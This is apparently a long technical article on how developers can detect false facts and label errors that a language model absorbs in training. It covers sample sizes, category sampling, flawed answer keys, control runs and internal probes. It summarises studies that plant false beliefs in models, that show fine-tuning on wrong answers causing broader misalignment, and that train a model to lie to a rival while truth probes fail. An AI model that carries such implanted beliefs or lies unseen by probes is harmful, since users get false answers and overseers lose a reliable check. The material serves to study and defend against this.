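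Much of the remaining noise arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that averaging four answers halves the variance of a model's score, and that no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. The rest depends on which questions the developer picked, and only more questions will reduce it. For models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang reports that two models tested separately must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

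*evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, can calculate the required sample size. It has a simulation mode in which the user states what fraction of the questions are hard or easy for both models (*evalci*, 2026).

### Examples that resemble one another

All of these formulas assume that the examples are independent. Ten proof steps from each of 30 proofs make 300 examples, but they may provide much less information than 300 unrelated steps, because a single error in interpreting a proof is likely to make the model fail several of its steps.

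Miller measured this effect on standard test sets. One reading-comprehension set has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its correct standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was 3.05 times the value calculated by assuming the questions were independent. Because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the standard error, those 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of school mathematics problems translated into many languages and only 1.10 for another reading test. The effect varies enough between test sets to be worth measuring.

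A simple check is to compare a model with itself, since there is no true difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this null test, applying its whole procedure to two samples from one model. If the procedure raises alarms more often than it should, its error bars are too narrow. The paper also treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating error bars.

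### Testing at many checkpoints

Running known-outcome examples at every checkpoint takes little compute once the examples exist, but each test is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 20 independent tests of a healthy model would produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers to the same questions, but it is still well above 5%.

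The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each checkpoint must meet a 0.25% standard. With separate sets of examples for the two models, this raises the number of examples needed from 830 to about 1,800. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* includes, applies that strict standard only to the strongest result and relaxes it slightly for each one after. The library also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows some false alarms but limits their share of all alarms. A developer can avoid most of the increase by choosing one checkpoint in advance, normally the last, as the real test and using the others only to estimate when a problem began.

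Bad results at 20 checkpoints in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if the 300 examples happen to be unusually hard, the model will do badly on them every time. Wang makes this point about training curves in general. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so fluctuations in the curve reflect variation in the model's answers but not the chance variation in which questions were chosen.

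Pooling checkpoints detects a difference between training runs better than testing one checkpoint at a time. Wang compared two runs on 500 software tasks, and one appeared to be ahead throughout. With one answer per task, a paired test put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, which is borderline. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

### The proof steps again

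For the proof steps, the developer has to distinguish about 21 failures in 300 from the usual 9. If the developer already knows that the normal failure rate is 3%, a clean model would have 21 or more failures in fewer than 1 in 2,000 tests. Flagging every model with 15 or more failures would catch more than 90% of models with this blind spot and wrongly flag about 4% of clean models.

A developer who doesn't know the normal rate needs the control run, and giving both models the same examples can make the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the suspect model fails 21 of 300 examples and the control fails 9. If the models answered separate sets, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time. If they answered the same set, and the suspect model failed the control's 9 plus 12 others, all 12 disagreements would count against the suspect model. The chance of that is 1 in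 4,096, the same as getting twelve heads in a row.

If the bad category has only 40 steps instead of 400, with 60% of the labels still wrong, the model still misjudges every step in it. But on average only about one of the 300 examples falls in the category, and there is a 30% chance that none does. The error therefore raises the expected number of failures only from 9 to about 10. The alarm at 15 would go off for about 9% of such models, compared with 4% of clean ones, so the test would usually miss the error.

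Adding more random examples is a poor way to restore the chance of detection. Even if the normal failure rate were known exactly, an 80% chance of detection would need about 12,400 examples, more than the whole training set. With a control run that made exactly the same ordinary mistakes, it would need about 1,700.

### Sampling by category

The developer can do much better with the same 300 examples by choosing how to distribute them across kinds of step. Suppose there are 25 recognisable kinds and the developer takes 12 examples of each. The model now fails all 12 from the 40-step category. A clean model with a 3% failure rate would fail four or more out of 12 only about once in 3,000 times, so an alarm set at four failures would rarely be false, even across 25 kinds.

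Detecting this error takes fewer than twelve examples. A clean model would fail three examples out of three only about once in 37,000 times, so the developer could cover 100 categories with three examples each. If the model has completely absorbed an error, testing a few examples in each of many categories is better than testing many examples in a few. If the model gets only a third of a category wrong, three examples will often miss the error, so larger groups are worth using.

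Ordinary mistakes are not evenly spread across categories. A clean model that fails 30% of a difficult category will fail three out of three examples there about once in 37 times. Comparing each category with a control run accounts for this. The raw total also no longer estimates the failure rate on real inputs. In the version with 25 kinds, the model fails about 21 of the 300 examples, or 7%, but it fails only 3.4% of ordinary proof steps, because the bad category makes up 4% of the examples and 0.4% of the steps. To recover the true rate, the developer has to weight each category's failure rate by its share of real inputs.

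The serious difficulty is that the developer has to choose the categories before knowing where the error is. If the developer had grouped the 40 bad steps with 400 sound ones under "calculus", only about one of the 12 calculus examples would test the error, which is no better than random sampling. Dividing the data by the source of the labels (annotator, script or batch) as well as by subject makes sense because mistakes from a faulty source tend to be concentrated in one place. Any such division can still miss an error confined to a single fact or one rare condition, so a sensible design also includes some randomly chosen examples, the only ones that don't depend on the developer's guess about where the error is.

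### When the known answers are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited the test sets of ten standard datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item that the researchers sent for checking. They found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of sketches. The figure for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was 6%. Experts then reviewed a sample that included images the program had not flagged, spending 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. Their findings put the true figure for ImageNet closer to 20%.

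At an error rate of 3.3%, about ten of the developer's 300 known answers would be wrong. A cleanly trained model would then appear to fail about 18 examples, which is above the alarm threshold of 15. The problem gets worse as the developer looks for rarer errors. Finding errors on 0.1% of inputs takes 3,000 examples, and if 0.1% of the known answers are wrong, those wrong answers alone will produce about three failures. Larger sets of examples therefore need more accurate answers.

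Reference answers can be wrong even when a program computes them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of 300 tax problems whose reference answers came from a program. Under the instructions given to the models, a certain line of the tax form could not go below zero, but the program left that rule out. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are mistakes in the answer key. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and the answer key 3.3% of the time, about three-quarters of the apparent failures will come from errors in the key. Recent audits have found an even greater imbalance. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors attributed 148 of 152 cases from three physics benchmarks to faults in the benchmark or the grading program, and only four to mistakes by the model. Many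 of the faults were in the grading, so a correct reference answer is not enough if the grader can't recognise a correct reply.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, most of which leading models had missed or disagreed about. It kept 125 flags for keys that seemed wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another choice. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three points and hardly changed their ranking. Errors that affect every model alike do little harm when models are compared on the same questions, but much more when a developer compares one model's failures with a fixed threshold.

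Rechecking the known answer to every failed example removes most false alarms, and it takes little work because there are only a few dozen to recheck. But nobody rechecks the examples the model passes, so if the known answer is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the example counts in the model's favour.

### Shared mistakes

Wrong answers of this kind are the dangerous ones, because a model learns to give them if the people who wrote the known answers make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the training data.

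Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) showed the effect in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, using tweets in which each word is labelled as a noun, verb and so on. Experts had labelled the tweets, and crowd workers had later labelled them again. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the experts' labels with different ones and trained a model at each level of replacement. When the replacements were random, the model's accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high. When they were mistakes that a majority of the crowd workers had made, that accuracy fell steadily as the mistakes increased, while accuracy on test data containing the same kind of mistakes appeared to rise.

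The same thing can happen with the proof steps. If someone with the labeller's blind spot supplied the "known" answers in the original category of 400 steps, about 7 of the 12 would be wrong. The corrupted model would then appear to fail about 13 of the 300, and a clean model about 16. If all 12 answers were wrong, the corrupted model would appear to fail 9 and the clean one 20, almost the reverse of the truth.

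Northcutt and colleagues saw something similar in real models. They ranked 34 models on only the ImageNet pictures found to be mislabelled. The model that came first by the original labels came 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that came last moved up to first. Some reversal is expected, since a model that matches the wrong label on a picture can't also match the right one. But that doesn't explain why larger models matched the wrong labels more often. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at learning the labellers' habits, including the bad ones. Over the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

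Flawed answers can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. In *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), Chong and colleagues chose among 25 versions of a film-review classifier. Using a clean set of examples, they picked the best version, which had a true accuracy of 95.8%. With realistic errors in 5% of the answers, they picked the tenth best, at 94.2%.

Independence from the labeller therefore matters more in the known answers than overall accuracy. A reference source that is wrong on only 2.4% of examples hides the labeller's error completely if the labeller is wrong on the same ones, whereas scattered mistakes on 3% of examples add noise that a control run largely cancels. AI auditors call for caution for the same reason. The medical audit included 94 questions that every model missed and on which at least eight of the twelve models gave the same alternative answer. The auditor's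 objection to the key held up in 59 of these, and in 45 its own answer was the one the models preferred. The keys may well be wrong, but models trained on similar text can also share a misconception. The questions the audit flagged are available for clinicians to review.

### Semi-verified learning

So far the known answers have only been used for testing. A branch of learning theory studies how much a few verified answers can help in extracting the truth from a large body of bad data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider a data set in which an unknown share α of the points is real and the rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary. In their semi-verified model, the learner also receives k verified points, drawn from the same source as the real ones.

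When α, the fraction of the data that is real, is one half or less, the untrusted data alone isn't enough to identify the right answer. At one half, for example, the fake data might be an exact copy of the real data, shifted some distance away, and a learner couldn't tell which was which. But a learner can often produce a short list of candidate answers with at least one that is nearly right, and the verified points can then be used to choose among them.

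This takes surprisingly few points. Say there are m candidates, one of which is always correct, while each of the others is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs. A bad candidate gets through k random verified points without a failure with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, by the same reasoning as for a single model. The chance that any bad candidate gets through is therefore at most m(1 − ε)ᵏ. Keeping this below 5% requires

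k ≥ ln(m / 0.05) / −ln(1 − ε)

With ε at 10%, 100 candidates need 73 verified points and 10,000 candidates need 116. Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 adds only 43 points because k grows with the logarithm of m. But k grows much faster as the candidates become more alike. Separating two candidates that differ on only 40 proof steps in 10,000 takes about 750 random points, which is the same problem that small categories pose.

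Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found a setting where the number of verified answers doesn't depend on the size of the problem at all. There are n true-or-false items, and each of many reviewers rates a random r of them. A share α of the reviewers are good, meaning that they err independently with probability p, below one half. The others may conspire. A constant number of verified items is enough to recover nearly all the answers as long as

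α > 1 / (2 − 2p)ʳ

If good reviewers never make mistakes and each reviewer rates ten items, slightly more than one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough.

The condition comes from considering a single group of r items, which has 2ʳ possible combinations of ratings. Good reviewers give the entirely correct combination with probability (1 − p)ʳ. The condition ensures that α(1 − p)ʳ exceeds 1/2ʳ, so the correct combination makes up more than 1/2ʳ of the ratings whatever the bad reviewers do. The learner can therefore rule out every combination whose share is 1/2ʳ or less. This removes at least one combination in each group, because 1/2ʳ is the average share and they can't all exceed it. Only a limited number of substantially different overall solutions fit the remaining combinations across all the groups, and the learner uses the verified items to pick one. For instance, if every pair of items must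 be either both true or both false, then the items are all true or all false, and one verified item is enough to tell which. If α only equals the threshold, the bad reviewers can make all the combinations equally common, and the ratings contain no information.

The drawback is that the number of reviewers needed grows roughly as nʳ, where n is the number of items and r is the number of ratings per reviewer. For 10,000 items, two ratings per reviewer would require on the order of 100 million reviewers, and ten ratings per reviewer would be infeasible.

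The method in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer ratings and also needs only a constant number of verified answers when most of the workers are hostile. If a share α of the workers is honest, nearly all of them will answer any given item correctly, so a wrong answer can't win much more than 1 − α of the votes. A majority larger than that must be right. When the majority is smaller, a substantial group of workers is wrong whichever side is right, so the algorithm looks up the verified answer and removes the workers who answered incorrectly. The method requires honest workers to have an error rate below α/16, and it requires a type of classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn from correct labels.

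These results are less reassuring for the proof steps than they sound. Charikar and colleagues prove their guarantees for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, and the loss functions of large neural networks aren't convex. The other two results rely on comparing answers from many workers, whereas the proof steps have one labeller. The guarantees also allow a small share of wrong answers without limiting where they fall, so a learner guaranteed to be 99% accurate on 10,000 steps could still misjudge every step in a particular group of 40. Meister and Valiant give an example in which recovering every item would take a number of verified answers proportional to n.

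### Hidden test items for annotators

There is also research on how many honeypot questions employers should mix into annotators' work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, looked at workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ questions, of which k have known answers. The known ones reveal whether that worker tends to guess high or low, so that the employer can correct for it, but every one of them uses up a question that could have produced new data. In the simplest version of their model, the error in the final estimates is proportional to

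(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

and it is smallest when k is close to √ℓ. A worker who answers 100 questions should get nine or ten test items. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about 15. It can drop to almost none if the employer estimates everybody's bias jointly from all the answers, though this method can do badly when its assumptions about the workers are wrong.

The choice of items matters as well as the number. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied people who compare pairs of chatbot replies. They concluded that an item's right answer should be highly certain and its format should match that of ordinary items. They suggest using a few tens of items, or up to a hundred. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these realistic items with obvious attention checks such as "Please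 select the first option". Annotators who answered all the realistic items correctly also did better on the rest of the work than those who missed one. The corresponding gap for the attention checks was smaller.

Their method for finding items that are certain keeps the comparisons about which a model trained to predict human preferences is most confident. This would be a bad way to choose known-outcome examples, because it selects easy cases and relies on a model that may have learned from the same kind of labels.

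Test items lose their value once annotators recognise them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, note that items from a small pool keep recurring, and workers flag them. Employers can keep the pool fresh by using a program to generate new items. They can also stop hiding which items are tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues gave workers feedback on their test answers as they worked, and the best version of this improved accuracy by about 7% in a task that involved drawing boxes around faces.

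All of these items test the labeller, not the trained model. The square-root rule doesn't apply to known-outcome examples, because it balances test questions against paid work, and a held-out example takes nothing away from the training data. For the labeller who marked 10,000 proof steps, the rule would give about 100 test items. If the developer tested the model on 100 random examples instead of 300, with a similar false-alarm rate, the test would detect the original blind spot of 400 steps only about half the time.

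## Is it enough to check whether the model answers correctly?

No, a model can answer a known-outcome question correctly and still act on the false answer elsewhere. It can also give the false answer whenever somebody asks directly but rarely use it elsewhere. Researchers have found both patterns in models they trained on false statements. A developer learns more by also checking how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, what it writes, what it picks from a list, the activity inside the network, and a decision that depends on the fact.

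Checking only whether the model answers correctly can miss an error it learned in training, as the proof steps show. If the labeller had been wrong on 40% of the bad category instead of 60%, the model would pass all 12 or so of the known-outcome examples there, but it would give the correct verdicts a probability of only 60%, a margin of 0.41. A model that gives correct verdicts a probability of 97% has a margin of about 3.5. If a program drew verdicts at random in proportion to the first model's probabilities, as chatbots usually draw their words, it would get 40% of those steps wrong.

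### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu, who planted the sentence naming Berlin as the capital of France, built a game to test whether a false fact affects the decisions that depend on it. They trained eight existing language models further on matched pairs of corpora. One corpus in each pair had 1,000 extra sentences per target country that named the true capital. The other had the same sentences in the same places, but with a false capital.

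For the direct test, they gave each model five sentence openings about a country and compared the scores of the two capitals as continuations.

In the game, a board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. A player uses a fixed rule to pick the country's capital, based only on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is among four named cities. The model doesn't see the board, and its training included no games. Every card has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so the rule still picks the right card if the model gets one answer wrong. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

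| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked: true training → false training | True card picked: true training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
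| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

On the direct test, the models preferred the false capital almost every time. In the game, false training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over true training.

The rule allows for some mistakes, which explains some of this gap. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card usually needs three of those four answers to win. On a single separating question, the smallest model favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time after false training and 27% to 29% after true training. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favour the false capital in about 21% of games after false training and 6% or 7% after true training. These figures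 are very close to the actual results, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards.

The drop from 100% to 42.4% occurs before the rule is involved. The model had learned to give the false capital when finishing a sentence about the country, but much of that learning didn't carry over to questions about groups of cities.

Counting only the false picks would also understate the harm. Gemma's false picks rose by 10.3 points, but its correct picks fell by 26.4. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third, unrelated card.

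### Facts that pass the direct test

The opposite mismatch appeared when Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false sentences per country. The corpus for their two smallest models also contained 465 true sentences about each one, so 52% of the sentences about each country were false, and the margin formula predicts a near tie. At both model sizes, the true capital won the direct comparison in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs) and the false one won in 18.

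A right-or-wrong test would find no error in those 15 cases. But the researchers played 25 boards for each case, 375 in all. On 26 of those boards, the smallest model picked the false card where its truthfully trained counterpart picked the true one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 boards. For the next larger model, the counts were 12 and 1.5.

A pass-or-fail check doesn't show how close the model came to the other result. For the passing facts in the smallest model, the margin of the false capital over the true one moved from −18.4 to −0.15. Tian and Rizoiu measure this margin in natural-log units per token (a word or piece of a word), so the false capital's score rose from about a hundred-millionth of the true capital's to 86% of it. For the failing facts, the margin moved from −16.4 to +0.30. The two groups ended with similar margins, but on opposite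 sides of zero, the line between pass and fail.

Margins didn't reliably predict which facts would do the most harm in the game, though. The rank correlation between a country's margin and its shift towards false picks ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, doses and training runs. A collapsed margin is good evidence that the false sentences had an effect, but a poor predictor of how much they will change a particular decision.

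The wording of a question can also decide whether an error appears. Tian and Rizoiu asked a model trained on false capitals for the currency used in Chile's capital. It answered the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency, but when told to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions about the currency or continent of a capital, the model gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when told to name the capital first, and once when asked only for the answer. A model can recall a country's currency without recalling its capital, so asking only for the answer may bypass the error.

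A model can relearn a fact and still make wrong decisions that depend on it. In one experiment, the false sentences replaced every true sentence about the target countries, and the researchers then retrained the model on the true ones. In all three runs, it again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. It had picked the right card on 81% to 94% of boards before this retraining, but afterwards it did so on only 10.8% on average, worse than random guessing among eight cards. A truthfully trained model given the same extra training scored 88.4%.

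The repaired model's yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the questions. The old error had not survived in the game, where the model picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. When the original false sentences had appeared alongside true ones, the same kind of repair did much less damage, lowering accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation, Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely said police had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had charged 24 people with allegedly lighting fires on purpose, and 183 was the number facing any legal action, including cautions. Models trained on the posts described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a known-outcome test that checked only for that number would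 have missed the other eight.

### Control runs as a baseline

These comparisons rely on a control run. Tian and Rizoiu's control, model A, differs from the falsely trained model P only in that its sentences name the true capitals. They also trained a second clean model, B, on the same true sentences with a different random seed, because two runs on identical data still disagree on some boards. Writing T(X→Y) for the share of boards on which model X picks the true card and model Y picks the false one, they calculate

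excess = T(A→P) − ½ [T(A→B) + T(B→A)]

For the passing facts in the smallest model, T(A→P) is 26 boards out of 375, or 6.9%. Subtracting the clean models' disagreement of 0.8% leaves an excess of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the failing facts.

Model B can also replace A as the baseline, to check that the result doesn't depend on chance variation in one control. With 1,000 false sentences per country, the smallest model's false picks rose by 14.4 points over A and 14.8 points over B.

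Without a control run, a developer might blame false data for damage that any extra training would cause. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, a model trained to say that Spain's capital is Beijing scored 4.4 points lower than before the training. A control model trained on true data lost 4.1 points, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

The control can also reveal harm that a before-and-after comparison misses. With five worked examples in each MMLU prompt, the falsely trained model scored 72.1%, the same as the original model. But the control had improved to 73.2%, so the false data had lowered the score by about 1.2 points.

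The truthfully trained controls can also fail. When the researchers repeated the Spain experiment with other seeds, one control scored only 61.1%, which made its falsely trained counterpart look 10.4 points better. In another experiment, a truthfully trained Llama model answered all 12 capital questions correctly but responded to all 768 decision prompts by repeating a passage from its training text. The falsely trained version gave invalid replies to 648 of the same prompts. Without the control, those invalid replies would have looked like an effect of training on false capitals.

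Even in models that nobody has poisoned, direct answers can differ from behaviour in a task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, both alone and inside routine work requests that discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when it saw them alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the claims it corrected when it saw them alone went uncorrected in the task. If a model answers correctly when asked directly but gives a wrong result in a task, this is therefore weak evidence of an absorbed error until the developer knows how often the control does the same thing.

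### When the choices and the written answer disagree

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest known-outcome examples to grade, but a model can pass them and still write false answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Knowingly Wrong* with questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then make them worse in three rewrites. Another model rated each answer's wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. One trivia answer at the mildest level put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the worst level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

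They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, separately on each level, which means they trained an existing model a little further on that data. They then examined its answers to new questions in three ways:

- The answers it wrote were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on.
- Its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answer.
- A truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity and scores statements as true or false, had more trouble telling the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth as the training answers got worse.

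A developer who tested this model only with multiple-choice questions would conclude that it had learned nothing false, but users would see wrong answers in what it writes. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar disagreement when they compared the scores of the true and false capitals with what three models wrote. In 16 replies, a model stated the false capital even though the true one had the higher score. The reverse never happened. In both studies, a model could choose correctly between fixed options and still write something false, so a developer has to check its written answers to know what it will tell people.

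Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also link the disagreement to misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, on questions unrelated to the training subjects. For models fine-tuned on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest wrong training answers to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers less probability.

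They then studied single facts, using 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they trained a model on answers that asserted a false outcome. They measured how much of the original belief survived with the truth probe:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

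All of the models stated the false outcome when asked, but they differed in how much they still believed the true one. Models that believed the true outcome more strongly gave more misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set and 0.77 on another.

The amount of misalignment also depended on how the researchers produced the training answers. In one version, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome. In the other, they gave it a coherent description of a world where that outcome had happened. They removed these instructions before training, yet the second version still caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

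These are correlations across a dozen events, one of which (a fact about Pluto) didn't fit the pattern, and the researchers tested only one fine-tuning method on two families of models. Still, the correlations give developers a reason to compare written answers with multiple-choice probabilities. If a model writes the false answer but ranks the true one higher, its correct multiple-choice answer is no reassurance, and the mismatch may be a sign of problems well outside the subject of the question.

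A multiple-choice score can also be meaningless without any sign of it in the result. The usual scoring program compares the probabilities of the permitted answers and ignores everything else the model might write. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, used prompts that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Several models started to answer the quoted question instead. In one case, the letter A had a probability of almost 1, and the five numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths.

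The program still turned those five tiny probabilities into a forecast. Averaged over three models, such forecasts scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. They suggest adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers and treat a total below one half as a warning. This check is also useful for margins, because the difference between two answers' scores means little if the model would probably have written something else.

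### Readings from inside the network

Internal activity sometimes changes before behaviour does. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. The bad examples were insecure code in one series and subtly incorrect health advice in the other. The researchers then asked the models 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers.

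Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect, while with code the threshold was 75%. But one internal feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", became noticeably more active when only 5% of either data set (about 300 examples) was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into components that people can try to interpret. In ordinary text, the feature responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters.

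This result has limited scope because Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for. They chose the feature from 2.1 million candidates because it was more active in misaligned models and could make a normal model misbehave. They also compared the model before and after a short, narrow round of training. A developer who doesn't know what error to expect has no such feature to watch. The feature also tracks a tendency to misbehave, so a developer can't use it to check whether a particular fact is wrong.

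Probes that score the truth of statements are closer to what a known-outcome test needs, but different probes can disagree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of artificial documents that supported false facts. Standard truth probes mostly scored the implanted facts as true. Other probes, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, could pick out most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", because such a probe may respond to traces of the artificial documents.

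Their behavioural tests also gave conflicting results. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A more basic objection is that many truth probes don't measure truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work, and every one failed at least one of three tests of whether a probe confuses truth with something else. In one test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the probes did worse than guessing, because they tended to score the correctly formatted answer as the true one. The remaining probe got its rankings completely backwards in another test.

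Some of the probes also failed to distinguish a statement's truth from its likelihood. This is a serious problem for detecting errors learned in training, because training on a false statement makes the model more likely to produce it. Such a probe could indicate that the model now treats the statement as true when the model has only learned to produce it.

Better training data for the probe helps. When von Klinski and colleagues added questions the model had been told to answer falsely, their own probe passed all three tests. But they had built it with those tests in mind, and they expect other sources of confusion to remain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one scored well below chance on other kinds. The test cases can also be unsound. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models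 trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the cause of one such failure. A model learned to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the expected answer always match, can't tell them apart. On conversations with rivals it scored 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal activity, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

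Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for each condition can create differences that aren't in the model. When one model received 14 different instructions, the scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a new probe for each instruction, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed probe. A developer comparing a suspect model with its control should therefore prefer one fixed probe, though this doesn't fully solve the problem. Jayabahu gave all the instructions to the same model, whereas two training runs can change what a given pattern of activity means.

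### What to record, and what it costs

Margins are the easiest measure to add. A developer who has the model only needs to score two answers instead of noting which one scores higher, and can repeat this at every checkpoint. *Layer of Truth* (2025) measured margins on 52 factual questions at early, middle and late points in training, for several levels of false data. The main difficulty is choosing which wrong answer to compare with the right one. A proof step has only one wrong answer, but for an open question the developer may not know which falsehood the model has learned. Some commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a margin.

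Asking in several formats requires more answers and more grading. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a practical way to grade free-text replies, in which a second model compares each reply with the reference answer. This model agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another. In the same study, models could often pick the right option without seeing the question, which is another reason not to rely on multiple choice.

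Developers need to settle the wording of the questions and the grading rule before training ends, because both can greatly change the result. When Tian and Rizoiu asked a falsely trained Llama model for just the name of each capital, 1 of the 12 replies counted as false under a strict rule and 6 under a more lenient one. When they asked for a full sentence, the count was 11. A developer who tries several versions and reports the most alarming result will raise false alarms, as will one who repeats the test at many checkpoints.

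A downstream task takes the most work to design. The capital game needs 350 yes-or-no questions per country, instead of five direct comparisons, and the questions all measure the same fact, so they aren't 350 independent pieces of evidence. The clean model also has to be good at the task. For their repair experiments, Tian and Rizoiu screened nine combinations of model and type of fact, and abandoned six because the clean models played the game too badly. It makes sense to reserve such tasks for facts that matter in use, and for checking a model after a repair.

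A control run roughly doubles the cost of training, and a second clean run triples it. A control also needs correct data to replace the suspect data, which may be a bigger obstacle than money, since a developer with correct labels for everything would not need the untrusted ones. A control is more practical once other tests have narrowed the search. If a test by category points to steps that exchange two limits, experts can relabel those 400 steps, and the developer can train a control without having all 10,000 labels checked.

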